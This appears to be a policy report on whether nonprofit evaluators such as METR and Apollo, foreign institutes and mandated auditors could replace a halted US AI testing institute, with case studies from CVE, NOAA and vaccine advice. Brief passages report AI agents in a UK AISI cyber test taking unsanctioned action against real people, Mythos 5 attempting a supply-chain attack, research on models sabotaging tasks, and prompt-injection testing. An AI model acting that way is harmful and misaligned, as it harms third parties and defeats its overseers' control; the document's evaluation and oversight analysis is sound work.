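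The new company reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of Apollo and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The board had three seats at the time of the change, so the other two directors could outvote the mission director. Philanthropy still pays for some of the research. But Apollo now evaluates frontier developers while treating companies at the frontier of AI agents as the priority market for its product, a conflict of interest that METR doesn't have. A donor who wants a reserve evaluator to remain charitable should ask for that in the grant agreement, because an evaluator can change its legal form within a few years.

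SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, covers biological risk. In April 2025, it and academic partners released the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen for their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The questions are deliberately hard to answer by searching, so the result is good evidence that the model could troubleshoot experiments on paper. Only an uplift study could show whether a novice could carry out an experiment with the model's help.

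SecureBio's funding rules seem looser than METR's. Longterm Wiki lists SecureBio as a grantee of the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropies set up in 2023. The grant was to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. A pooled fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but some of the money still comes from the industry.

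### Who tested which models

Developers usually name outside testers in their system cards. The table combines those disclosures with the evaluators' own reports. It leaves out confidential tests, which could include many by the US institute.

| Model | Date of release or report | Outside evaluators on record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR |
| Mythos and Fable (Anthropic) | First half of 2026 | UK AISI |
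| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | June 2026 | METR, UK AISI |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | US institute, UK AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | METR |

Gray Swan is a company, and its part in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerned prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page take over a model. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber ability. METR's list of published evaluations has no report on Astra.

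That list, in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, has 15 entries going back to 2023. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. METR did the other three, all on Chinese models that anyone could download, without the developer's involvement. No entry is for a Google, Meta or xAI model, though Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report. The reserve capacity is therefore concentrated on two companies, whereas the US institute has agreements with five.

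### People and methods move in both directions

Others have made the opposite move to Christiano's, from government to nonprofits. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the US institute, went to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. He spoke at the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators. But not everyone who leaves government joins a nonprofit. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

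Evaluation methods move between nonprofits and governments more easily than staff do. In 2024, METR sent the US institute suggestions on how to draw out a model's full abilities and how to test safeguards. METR's current time-horizon tests run on Inspect, free software from UK AISI. METR has also released Hawk, a platform for running very large batches of evaluations, which at least one government unit uses. In an account of its auditing role, METR once offered to help governments and other auditors run test protocols that it designed.

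These exchanges would make it easier to rebuild a closed agency, since new staff could start with familiar software. They also create conflicts of interest. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. A federal employee on that board would normally have to stay out of work on OpenAI, so the appointment also shows how quickly a government's expertise can pass to a company it tests.

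### Access on the developers' terms

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says they changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

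Other arrangements have similar limits. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings. A month later, METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Newsroom America described the study as heavily redacted.

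OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. Nobody could make Altman keep that pledge. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

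Gyges is right that nonprofits can't compel developers to give them access, but the US institute can't either. Developers can also refuse government testers, as two reportedly did to UK AISI in September. Replacing the institute with a nonprofit would therefore lose less access than it first appears. A nonprofit can also complain publicly when a developer refuses access, which officials usually can't do.

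Nonprofits lack the government backing that a state tester has when it requests access. A developer may cooperate with a government tester to avoid regulation or win contracts, and it may cooperate with nonprofits partly for the same reasons. In their announcements, both Anthropic and OpenAI linked their new arrangements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Access for nonprofits could therefore shrink if official interest faded.

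### Secrets and legal powers

A nonprofit without cleared staff can't use classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, so it can't tell whether a model's answer matches a secret design. Nonprofits also can't compel companies to hand over documents. After the Hugging Face attack, two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They wanted a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and bring in groups like METR for their expertise.

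Security clearances matter less in biology and cybersecurity, and some nonprofits hold them. RAND, a research organisation whose staff take part in the AI Evaluator Forum, has done classified work for the government for decades. But the government grants clearances and can withdraw them, so nonprofits that depend on them would be least reliable as a reserve under a hostile administration.

Developers also have secrets to protect, and a small organisation that holds them is an attractive target for attackers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which hides information from most of METR's own staff. In 2026 attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A worse breach could lead several companies to withdraw METR's access at once.

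### Few donors and high salaries

A charity can lose its funding as suddenly as an agency can. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for this work unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI and runs benchmarks, faces this risk. Its *Our funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch would need to replace a very large share of its funding.

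METR has more donors, so no single donor could close it by leaving. But donors who talk to each other and share a view of AI risk may change their minds together. METR's rules also bar gifts from Anthropic employees, many of whom have presumably become rich from the company's stock market listing and would be natural supporters of AI evaluation. The rule protects METR's credibility, but METR will probably have to turn down more money over time to keep it.

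Congress and private donors are unlikely to cut funding for the same reasons in the same year. METR raised $71 million while the US institute's appropriation stayed flat. This is decent evidence that donors can respond faster than Congress, though it covers only one organisation in an unusually good fundraising year.

Pay is a harder problem. Barnes wrote that hiring was METR's main constraint and that fundraising limited hiring, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. A nonprofit can't offer equity that might multiply in value, but it can pay more than federal scales allow, let people publish, and hire foreign citizens, which federal agencies often can't do. METR has recruited from OpenAI, and an Anthropic employee joined it in September 2026, so some people will accept less money for this work, but a rebuilt agency would have to persuade them to take another pay cut.

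### When the government is hostile to nonprofits too

Officials who distrust their own testing unit may also distrust outside evaluators associated with it. Curi reported that some White House officials consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. The criticism has some basis, because METR has ties to AI company employees that would probably require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to these employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

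METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses the conflicts it can't remove. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to the work. Both points are true, but they won't satisfy anyone who already distrusts the evaluators. A reserve would be politically safer if it included groups with different backgrounds and funders.

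An administration suspicious of nonprofit evaluators could keep them out of official testing programmes or discourage companies from working with them. Tax authorities could question their charitable status, as Trump publicly threatened in Harvard University's case in 2025. Export controls could also hinder them, because American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. If the Commerce Department placed export controls on an unreleased model, an evaluator with foreign staff might need a licence to test it.

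An administration can put pressure on a nonprofit evaluator, but not as quickly as it can instruct a federal employee. The law forbids the president to order a tax audit of a particular organisation, and a nonprofit can go to court while it continues to work. The First Amendment makes it very hard to stop a private group from publishing unclassified findings. METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, both testified to the Senate on AI incidents in September 2026, while members of Congress were still asking why the US institute had gone quiet.

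### Shared rules for independence and access

If each evaluator negotiates alone, a developer can choose the one that asks for the least access. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that METR, Apollo and Transluce "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". A common standard for access would help if enough good evaluators refused to work below it.

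The AI Evaluator Forum is the main attempt to set a standard for independent evaluations. METR helped launch it, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). People from SecureBio, RAND and Transluce spoke at the launch, where the forum planned to release the standard. In September, Apollo Research published its own principles for evaluators who work inside companies, which call for public reports organised around specific safety claims. Apollo argued that evaluators need the same access as employees, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier.

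Anthropic's October criteria say evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's results, check them by another method, or add missing expertise. But it recommends them only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer.

Governments have also shown some interest. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The network has ten members, including the United States and Britain. The science still limits all these efforts, and a standard for access can't settle whether the tests measure the right things. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of testing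 methods and the field's independence.

### Which functions nonprofits can replace

The ratings below compare nonprofits with the US institute as it worked before the June 2026 halt. They assume that donors keep paying and that developers cooperate about as much as they did in autumn 2026.

| Function | Can nonprofits replace it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping unclassified testing skills in use | Fully | They already employ specialists, who keep testing new models |
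| Developing test methods and software | Fully | Governments already use some of their tools |
| Testing open-weight models | Fully | Anyone can download the models |
| Testing unreleased models | Partly | Developers choose whom to admit, and coverage is uneven |
| Publishing results | Partly | Developers can redact private information |
| Judging biological and cyber risks | Partly | Many tests need no secrets, but some threat information is classified |
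| Investigating incidents | Partly | The company has to consent and can limit the scope |
| Advising Congress and agencies | Partly | They can testify and brief, but have no seat in internal meetings |
| Judging nuclear risk with classified data | Not at all | The Energy Department and other agencies control the knowledge |
| Coordinating tests across federal agencies | Not at all | Only the government can direct its own agencies |
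| Representing the United States abroad | Not at all | This requires official authority |

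## What happened when nonprofits took over other government functions

No government has closed its AI testing unit, so nobody has seen nonprofits try to replace one. But in 2025 the US government dropped, or nearly dropped, several other kinds of expert work that outsiders might have continued. A nonprofit took over a database of disaster costs within six months, but nobody took over the work of a board that investigated major cyber attacks. The outcomes for a catalogue of software flaws and the government's vaccine advice fell between these two.

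### The CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns numbers to security flaws found in software, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Before the programme began in 1999, one vulnerability database listed a flaw as "nfs-guess" while a scanning tool called it "NFS file handle guessing check" (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025, *CVE at a Crossroads*). The US government has always paid for the programme, most recently through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, operates it under contract.

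On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its CVE contract would end the next day. Late that night, CISA extended it for 11 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), and the service never stopped. Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said the problem was contract administration, not funding. That may be true, although CISA was letting other contracts lapse at the time, and a lapse caused by paperwork would also have stopped the work.

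The next day, members of the programme's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to house the catalogue outside government. Leiserson and colleagues date its formation to August 2024, so its founders had seen the danger early. But Krebs on Security (2025) noted that its website was less than a day old and contained only a press release. CISA had signed the extension the night before, so the Foundation's launch can't have saved the programme.

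The CVE Foundation had the right people, since seven of the eight participants named in its FAQ were sitting members of the CVE board. But that board only advises, while MITRE controls the programme's procedures and most of its software. The board also couldn't find out what the work cost, which makes it hard to raise money for a takeover. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo as CISA, board members debate path* put the MITRE contract at $57.8 million, and sources in CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* disagreed over whether CISA spent $25 million or $60 million a year.

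The Foundation never had to prove it could pay for the programme. Its treasurer, Pete Allor, told CyberScoop in autumn 2025 that it was working from a budget in the "low eight-figure" range. One backer was waiting for a second to commit publicly, and Allor expected announcements within weeks. A blogger who follows the programme wrote in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* that the Foundation had more than enough pledged, but named no donors.

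CISA wanted to keep the programme. In September 2025, Andersen's *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* argued that CISA should lead it and warned that private owners would have conflicts of interest. The CVE Board (2026) minutes for 21 January record an assurance that there was "no funding cliff in March", when the extension was due to end. By March, CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Sources in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) said the programme had become a protected line in CISA's budget. The Foundation began to reconsider its role, and Allor questioned the point of fighting for control of the programme when it could be used as it was.

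MITRE was still running meetings of the CVE Board in August 2026, with several of the Foundation's founders present, so the Foundation never tested whether it could run the catalogue. It may still have helped by giving CISA a competitor and a reason to secure the funding. But foreign governments were complaining too, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The catalogue would have been easier to rescue than its cost suggests. The Record reported that the federal contract paid for the website and about a dozen analysts, while software companies and other contributors around the world wrote about 90% of the entries without federal money. These contributors had reason to continue because they also need a common numbering system. Anyone can also download the existing records in bulk.

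NIST runs a related database, the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity ratings and other details to CVE records. A contract for the staff who did this work actually lapsed in early 2024. NIST later found the money to restart, but Leiserson and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that it still hadn't processed the backlog. Restoring the old level of funding wasn't enough to catch up because new flaws had kept arriving while the work was stopped.

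Congress may yet give the CVE programme a firmer legal basis. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the contract scare led to a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill. Tod Beardsley, a board member who also helped to found the Foundation, described the amendment for the security company runZero. The amendment would put the programme under CISA, let appropriated money remain available until spent, and allow the removal of board members only for specific causes. On 30 June the House voted down the rule for debating the bill, so members didn't get to the amendment. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA officials saw some value in a law but warned against rigid rules.

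Secure funding hasn't solved all of the program's problems. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical of a plan CISA published in September 2026 to improve the records. A month later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who represented CISA on the board, was leaving for another job.

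### The billion-dollar disaster database

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's weather and climate agency, kept a database of every American weather disaster since 1980 that caused at least $1 billion in damage, adjusted for inflation. By the end of 2024, it listed 403 events that together cost more than $2.9 trillion. Insurers, journalists and members of Congress used it. In May 2025, NOAA announced that it would stop updating the database, citing changed priorities and staffing, but it left the old records online.

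Climate Central, a nonprofit that researches climate change and explains it to the public, hired Adam Smith, the scientist who had led the database at NOAA, and relaunched the record on 22 October 2025, five and a half months after NOAA's announcement. The first update listed 14 disasters in the first half of 2025, with losses of about $101 billion, most of it from the January wildfires in Los Angeles. In January 2026, Climate Central published full-year figures of 23 disasters and about $115 billion in losses. The interruption left no data missing, because analysts can estimate a disaster's cost just as well months later.

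Hiring Smith probably mattered more than having the old files. NOAA had published its methods in outline, but the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued in 2024 that outsiders couldn't trace how it had reached many of its figures. An organization working only from the published material would have had to guess some of NOAA's choices, and its new numbers might not have been comparable with the old ones.

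Money was less of an obstacle for Climate Central than for the CVE Foundation. Climate Central already had staff, donors and a reputation, so it did not have to build an organization first. The project was also small, because most of the work is combining loss figures that others collect.

Some of those figures come from private insurance data, which an outside group has to obtain by agreement. Others come from federal records, including those for disaster aid, flood insurance and crop insurance, so Climate Central still depends on agencies that an administration could tell to stop publishing. The database also no longer carries NOAA's name. People who already suspected that the count exaggerated climate change will find it easier to dismiss when it comes from a group known for climate communication.

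### Federal vaccine advice

For decades, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members on 9 June 2025. He soon appointed new ones, several of whom had criticised vaccines.

Six weeks before the dismissals, a substitute was already forming, with money and leaders in place. In April, the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy at the University of Minnesota had launched the Vaccine Integrity Project with a gift from iAlumbra, a foundation started by the Walmart heir Christy Walton. A former head of the Food and Drug Administration and a former president of the National Academy of Medicine led the project's steering committee.

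Ten weeks later, on 19 August, the project presented a review of the evidence on vaccines for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), in time for the autumn season. The New England Journal of Medicine later published it. The project left the recommendations to medical societies, which already had their members' trust and their own procedures. That same day, the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had issued vaccine schedules long before this dispute, recommended COVID-19 vaccination for children under two, although Kennedy had withdrawn the federal recommendation for healthy children in May. In early 2026, the American Medical Association joined the project in organizing reviews for the next respiratory season.

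Outsiders replaced the scientific review quickly, mostly because they could read the same published studies as the government. They had less access to unpublished safety data. The CDC looks for rare side effects in patient records from a group of health systems, and a review of published studies may miss a problem that only those records would show.

The nonprofits also couldn't replace ACIP's legal effects. Under federal law, most private insurers have to cover the vaccines that ACIP recommends and the CDC adopts. ACIP's votes also decide which vaccines the government buys for roughly half of American children. A university project has no such power, however good its evidence. A trade association for insurers promised to keep covering everything that ACIP had recommended as of 1 September 2025, but only until the end of 2026. Several states tied their rules to the medical societies' advice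 instead of ACIP's. These fixes depended on decisions by companies and state governments, and families still got different advice from different sources.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated serious cyber attacks, roughly as accident investigators study plane crashes. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its 15 members came from government and the security industry. In April 2024 it reported on a Chinese operation that broke into email accounts hosted by Microsoft, including the Commerce Secretary's. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and it criticised the company's security culture.

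On 20 January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into several American telephone companies, and it never finished. Biden's order establishing the board stayed in force, so the board still had a legal basis but no members. The Office of Technology Assessment is in a similar position, because its statute is still in force but it has no funding.

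Nobody appears to have replaced it in the 22 months since. Government agencies have issued technical advice about Salt Typhoon, and security companies have published research on the group, but neither is an independent account of how the phone companies failed. A successor might have investigated the 2026 Hugging Face attack.

The former members still had their skills, and many had jobs in the industry, but companies had no reason to talk to them, so a private group asking the board's questions would have got less information. The board itself had no power to demand documents, though its supporters had asked Congress to grant it. Microsoft cooperated anyway, presumably because refusing a government inquiry would have looked bad and might have angered the government, an important customer.

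AT&T and Verizon hired Mandiant, a private security firm, to assess their networks after the Salt Typhoon hacks. Senator Maria Cantwell asked for the assessments and said the companies had blocked their release. Expertise was available outside government, but the companies under investigation controlled the results.

### Four conditions for a takeover

Most of the differences between these cases seem to come from whether the data was public, whether the original experts moved to the nonprofit, whether the work could be done without legal powers or private access, and whether funding was ready. The last column of the table applies these four factors to AI evaluation.

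| | CVE catalogue | Disaster database | Vaccine advice | Cyber Safety Review Board | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data? | Records yes, contract no | Mostly | Published studies yes, some safety data no | No | Only for open-weight models |
| Did the experts move? | Ready to | Yes, the lead scientist | Partly | No | Some already have |
| Possible without legal powers or private access? | Mostly | Mostly | Evidence review only | No | Open-weight models only |
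| Money ready? | Never shown | Yes | Yes, for reviews | No | Yes, at METR |
| Gap | None | 5½ months | 10 weeks for the first review | 22 months and continuing | – |
| Result | Government kept it | Full takeover | Science replaced, legal effects not | No replacement | – |

Four cases can't show how much each condition matters, particularly when the database did well on every condition and the review board did well on none. All four also come from one administration, and journalists noticed all of them. Many smaller datasets and panels probably ended without anyone trying to save them, so the share of successes here can't be used to estimate the usual odds.

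Still, two of the cases help separate the conditions. The vaccine project had money, expertise and plenty of published evidence, but it couldn't make an insurer pay for a shot, and more of those three things would not have changed that. The CVE Foundation had the experts and mostly public data, but after months of work it could not name a donor, so having the right people doesn't guarantee funding.

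The CVE case also shows that nonprofit status offers little protection on its own. MITRE is a nonprofit, but the catalogue nearly stopped because a single agency paid for it. METR is in a stronger position because it has several donors.

### Where AI evaluation differs

AI evaluation has advantages in staffing and funding if nonprofits need to take it over. Specialists already move between government and nonprofits, and METR raised its money while the US institute was still running. The CVE Foundation, by contrast, started looking for money in the middle of a crisis. An existing AI evaluator doesn't have to hire a team and set up its finances just as a government unit closes.

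The disaster database is a fair comparison for open-weight models, because a former government tester could repeat much of the old work at a nonprofit, except for tests that need classified knowledge.

Testing unreleased models is closer to the review board's cases, because the developer has the evidence and can refuse to share it. Testers who leave the US institute take their skills with them, but the agreements that gave them access to models stay with the agency. Software companies keep contributing to the CVE catalogue because a common list helps them, and counting hurricane damage doesn't require the consent of a party under review. An AI developer may gain from outside testing, especially if customers ask for it, but it may also prefer that nobody find a problem just before a launch.

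Like the US institute, the review board had no legal power to demand access, yet its work didn't survive outside government. Official standing alone can persuade a company to cooperate. The board's experience therefore supports the worry that nonprofits could lose access too if official interest in testing faded.

AI nonprofits would start with working relationships that the review board's former members did not have with the phone companies. METR and Apollo Research already have agreements with leading developers, and OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. These relationships could last for some time after a government unit closed. But OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and the phone companies' handling of Mandiant's assessments shows that such arrangements can fail when the findings are unwelcome.

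Delays would also do more harm in AI evaluation. Climate Central could fill in the missing months afterwards, but a test meant to influence a release is much less useful after the model is out. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a gap as long as the one in Climate Central's database could have covered both. The National Vulnerability Database suggests that a backlog could remain even after testing resumed. A nonprofit that had to negotiate access from the beginning would probably miss several models, even if it had money and staff on the first day.

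AI evaluation would be easier to replace than vaccine advice in one respect. No insurance rule or purchasing programme depends on the US institute's findings, so little legal force would be lost if a nonprofit did the evaluations instead, though officials might give its reports less attention.

Having several replacements is also less of a problem for AI evaluation than for the CVE catalogue. After the CVE scare, the European Union's database and a separate numbering system from Luxembourg gained prominence, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the programme failed. Leiserson and colleagues warn that competing systems could destroy the catalogue's main benefit, which is that there is only one. If two laboratories test the same AI model and disagree, the disagreement is worth investigating, so a funder doesn't need to choose a single successor to the US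 institute.

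## Foreign institutes, required audits and company partners as further protection

Evaluation capacity also exists in allied governments, in auditing firms that will soon gain customers because of a new Illinois law, and in companies that build tests with the US institute. A commerce secretary can't fire the people who work there, but most of these organizations depend on something that the American government or American AI companies could take away.

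### UK AISI's money, staff and legal basis

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, when it advertised for a director in June 2026. The US institute has less than a third as many staff, which would be fewer than about 67.

DSIT (2025) planned to give UK AISI £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to maintain its current operations. A flat £60 million buys less each year as prices rise. But in October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, but did not specify the period. If spread over the three years to 2029–30, the extra money would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

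Two published comparisons of the UK and US institutes' budgets differ mainly in what they count as American funding. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News used the $10 million appropriation and put the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer added half of the modernization fund loan, for a total of $15 million, and wrote that UK AISI had almost six times as much money. Neither gave its British figure, but DSIT's numbers produce both ratios at about $1.34 to the pound, the exchange rate implied in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

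| Comparison | UK AISI | US institute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, November 2026 | £60m ($80m) | $10m | 8.0 |
| Transformer, July 2026 | £66m ($88m) | $15m | 5.9 |
| 2027, if Congress grants the president's request | £60m ($80m) | $27m | 3.0 |

The eightfold figure is the better guide to 2026, because the £66 million budget ended in March and it isn't clear that the institute received the loan money that year. None of the three rows includes the extra £120 million.

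A four-year plan is steadier than an American appropriation, but it doesn't guarantee funding. DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to take money from programmes that underperform. Parliament also has to approve the department's funding every year.

UK AISI's legal position is no stronger than the US institute's. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of DSIT, so it has no legal existence apart from the department. In November 2024, then technology secretary Peter Kyle said the government would turn it into an arm's-length body, but two years later it is still inside the department. Recent reorganisations have instead brought agencies into DSIT, which absorbed the rural broadband agency in November 2025 and the UK Space Agency in April 2026 (DSIT, 2026).

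### Its tests of American models

By mid-2026 UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its cyber work is the easiest to follow because the institute keeps building harder simulated networks, called ranges, and reports which models can break into them.

In April 2026, UK AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's cyber range at the time, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, although The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that nobody was defending the network.

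UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) added times and costs.

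| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The result shows a large jump between two generations of model, and UK AISI said it supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both. But the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra or how the model would fare against an alert security team.

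OpenAI gave the testers access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the launch. Less than three weeks later, an ally had published alarming test results that named a leading American model. The US institute has reportedly been unable to publish anything similar since June.

The British reports can't replace everything an American institute does. UK AISI follows British priorities, has no seat in meetings in Washington, and can use only the secrets that American agencies choose to share with it. But anyone, including American officials, can read what it publishes. The two institutes also still work together, and they jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026.

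### Is UK AISI fragile too?

UK AISI also changed its name in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Some researchers feared that it would drop longer-term risks and work only on crime and national security. In a 2025 letter, the secretary of state at DSIT stressed the institute's ties to defence and intelligence bodies, but also said it had to consider risks that arise without a person directing the AI. Since then, UK AISI has published tests of whether Claude models act against their users' intentions, and work on monitoring AI agents that might sabotage their tasks. The renaming seems to have changed the institute's emphasis more than its research.

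The British institute has also survived more political change than its American counterpart. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and it has since received more money under another Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham. One of its two current directors, Henry de Zoete, used to advise Sunak on AI. An American administration, by contrast, dropped Collin Burns, reportedly because of the company he had worked for.

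Still, the next government need not be as generous. An election is due by August 2029, and a new minister could close or merge the unit without passing a law. In the June advertisement for a director, staying three years was an expectation, not a contractual term. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, November 2026) was addressed directly to the prime minister, which suggests good access to the top of government, but that closeness would also make a hostile prime minister more dangerous.

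UK AISI's weaker point is its dependence on the consent of American companies. DSIT reported that the institute had secured access agreements with the major developers, but it has no power to compel them. Refusals were reported in September 2026, but OpenAI was cooperating by 10 November, so its refusal either ended quickly or was never complete. UK AISI has said it expects to run other developers' models on Zero Energy, but the results published so far cover only OpenAI.

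A cyber test in 2026 also gave people reason to be wary of UK AISI. AI agents under its control took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the incident, published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its tests. The US institute could not be this open in its current position. But another such accident could lead ministers to restrict the testing or developers to withhold models.

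Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes UK AISI as in a delicate position as demands for regulation grow. If it became a regulator, it could require companies that do business in Britain to give it access, but they might stop sharing what they now share voluntarily. The British government also has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but the same ministers are responsible for both.

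The American government could interfere as well. Export controls like those it placed on Mythos and Fable can bar a company from giving a model to foreigners, including UK AISI, without a licence. An administration that wanted no public findings about an American model could order its own institute not to publish any and send the developer a letter blocking UK AISI's access.

### What the international network shares

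Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Britain and the United States, mostly share methods. In July 2025 they reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. A year later they met in Seoul to work on common best practice.

Agreements between two countries can go further. The UK and US institutes' April 2024 agreement covered joint tests, shared access to models and staff exchanges. UK AISI's May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart covers best practice and research findings.

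A government that had lost its testing unit could therefore get tested methods from the network's other members and perhaps borrow some of their staff. It would still need each developer's permission, since a company that lets UK AISI test a model hasn't agreed to let anyone else do so. Most members also have much smaller teams than UK AISI, so they would contribute ideas but not much testing.

### How an Illinois law pays for auditors

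Illinois has taken a different approach by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 7 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire a third party every year to conduct "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to comply.

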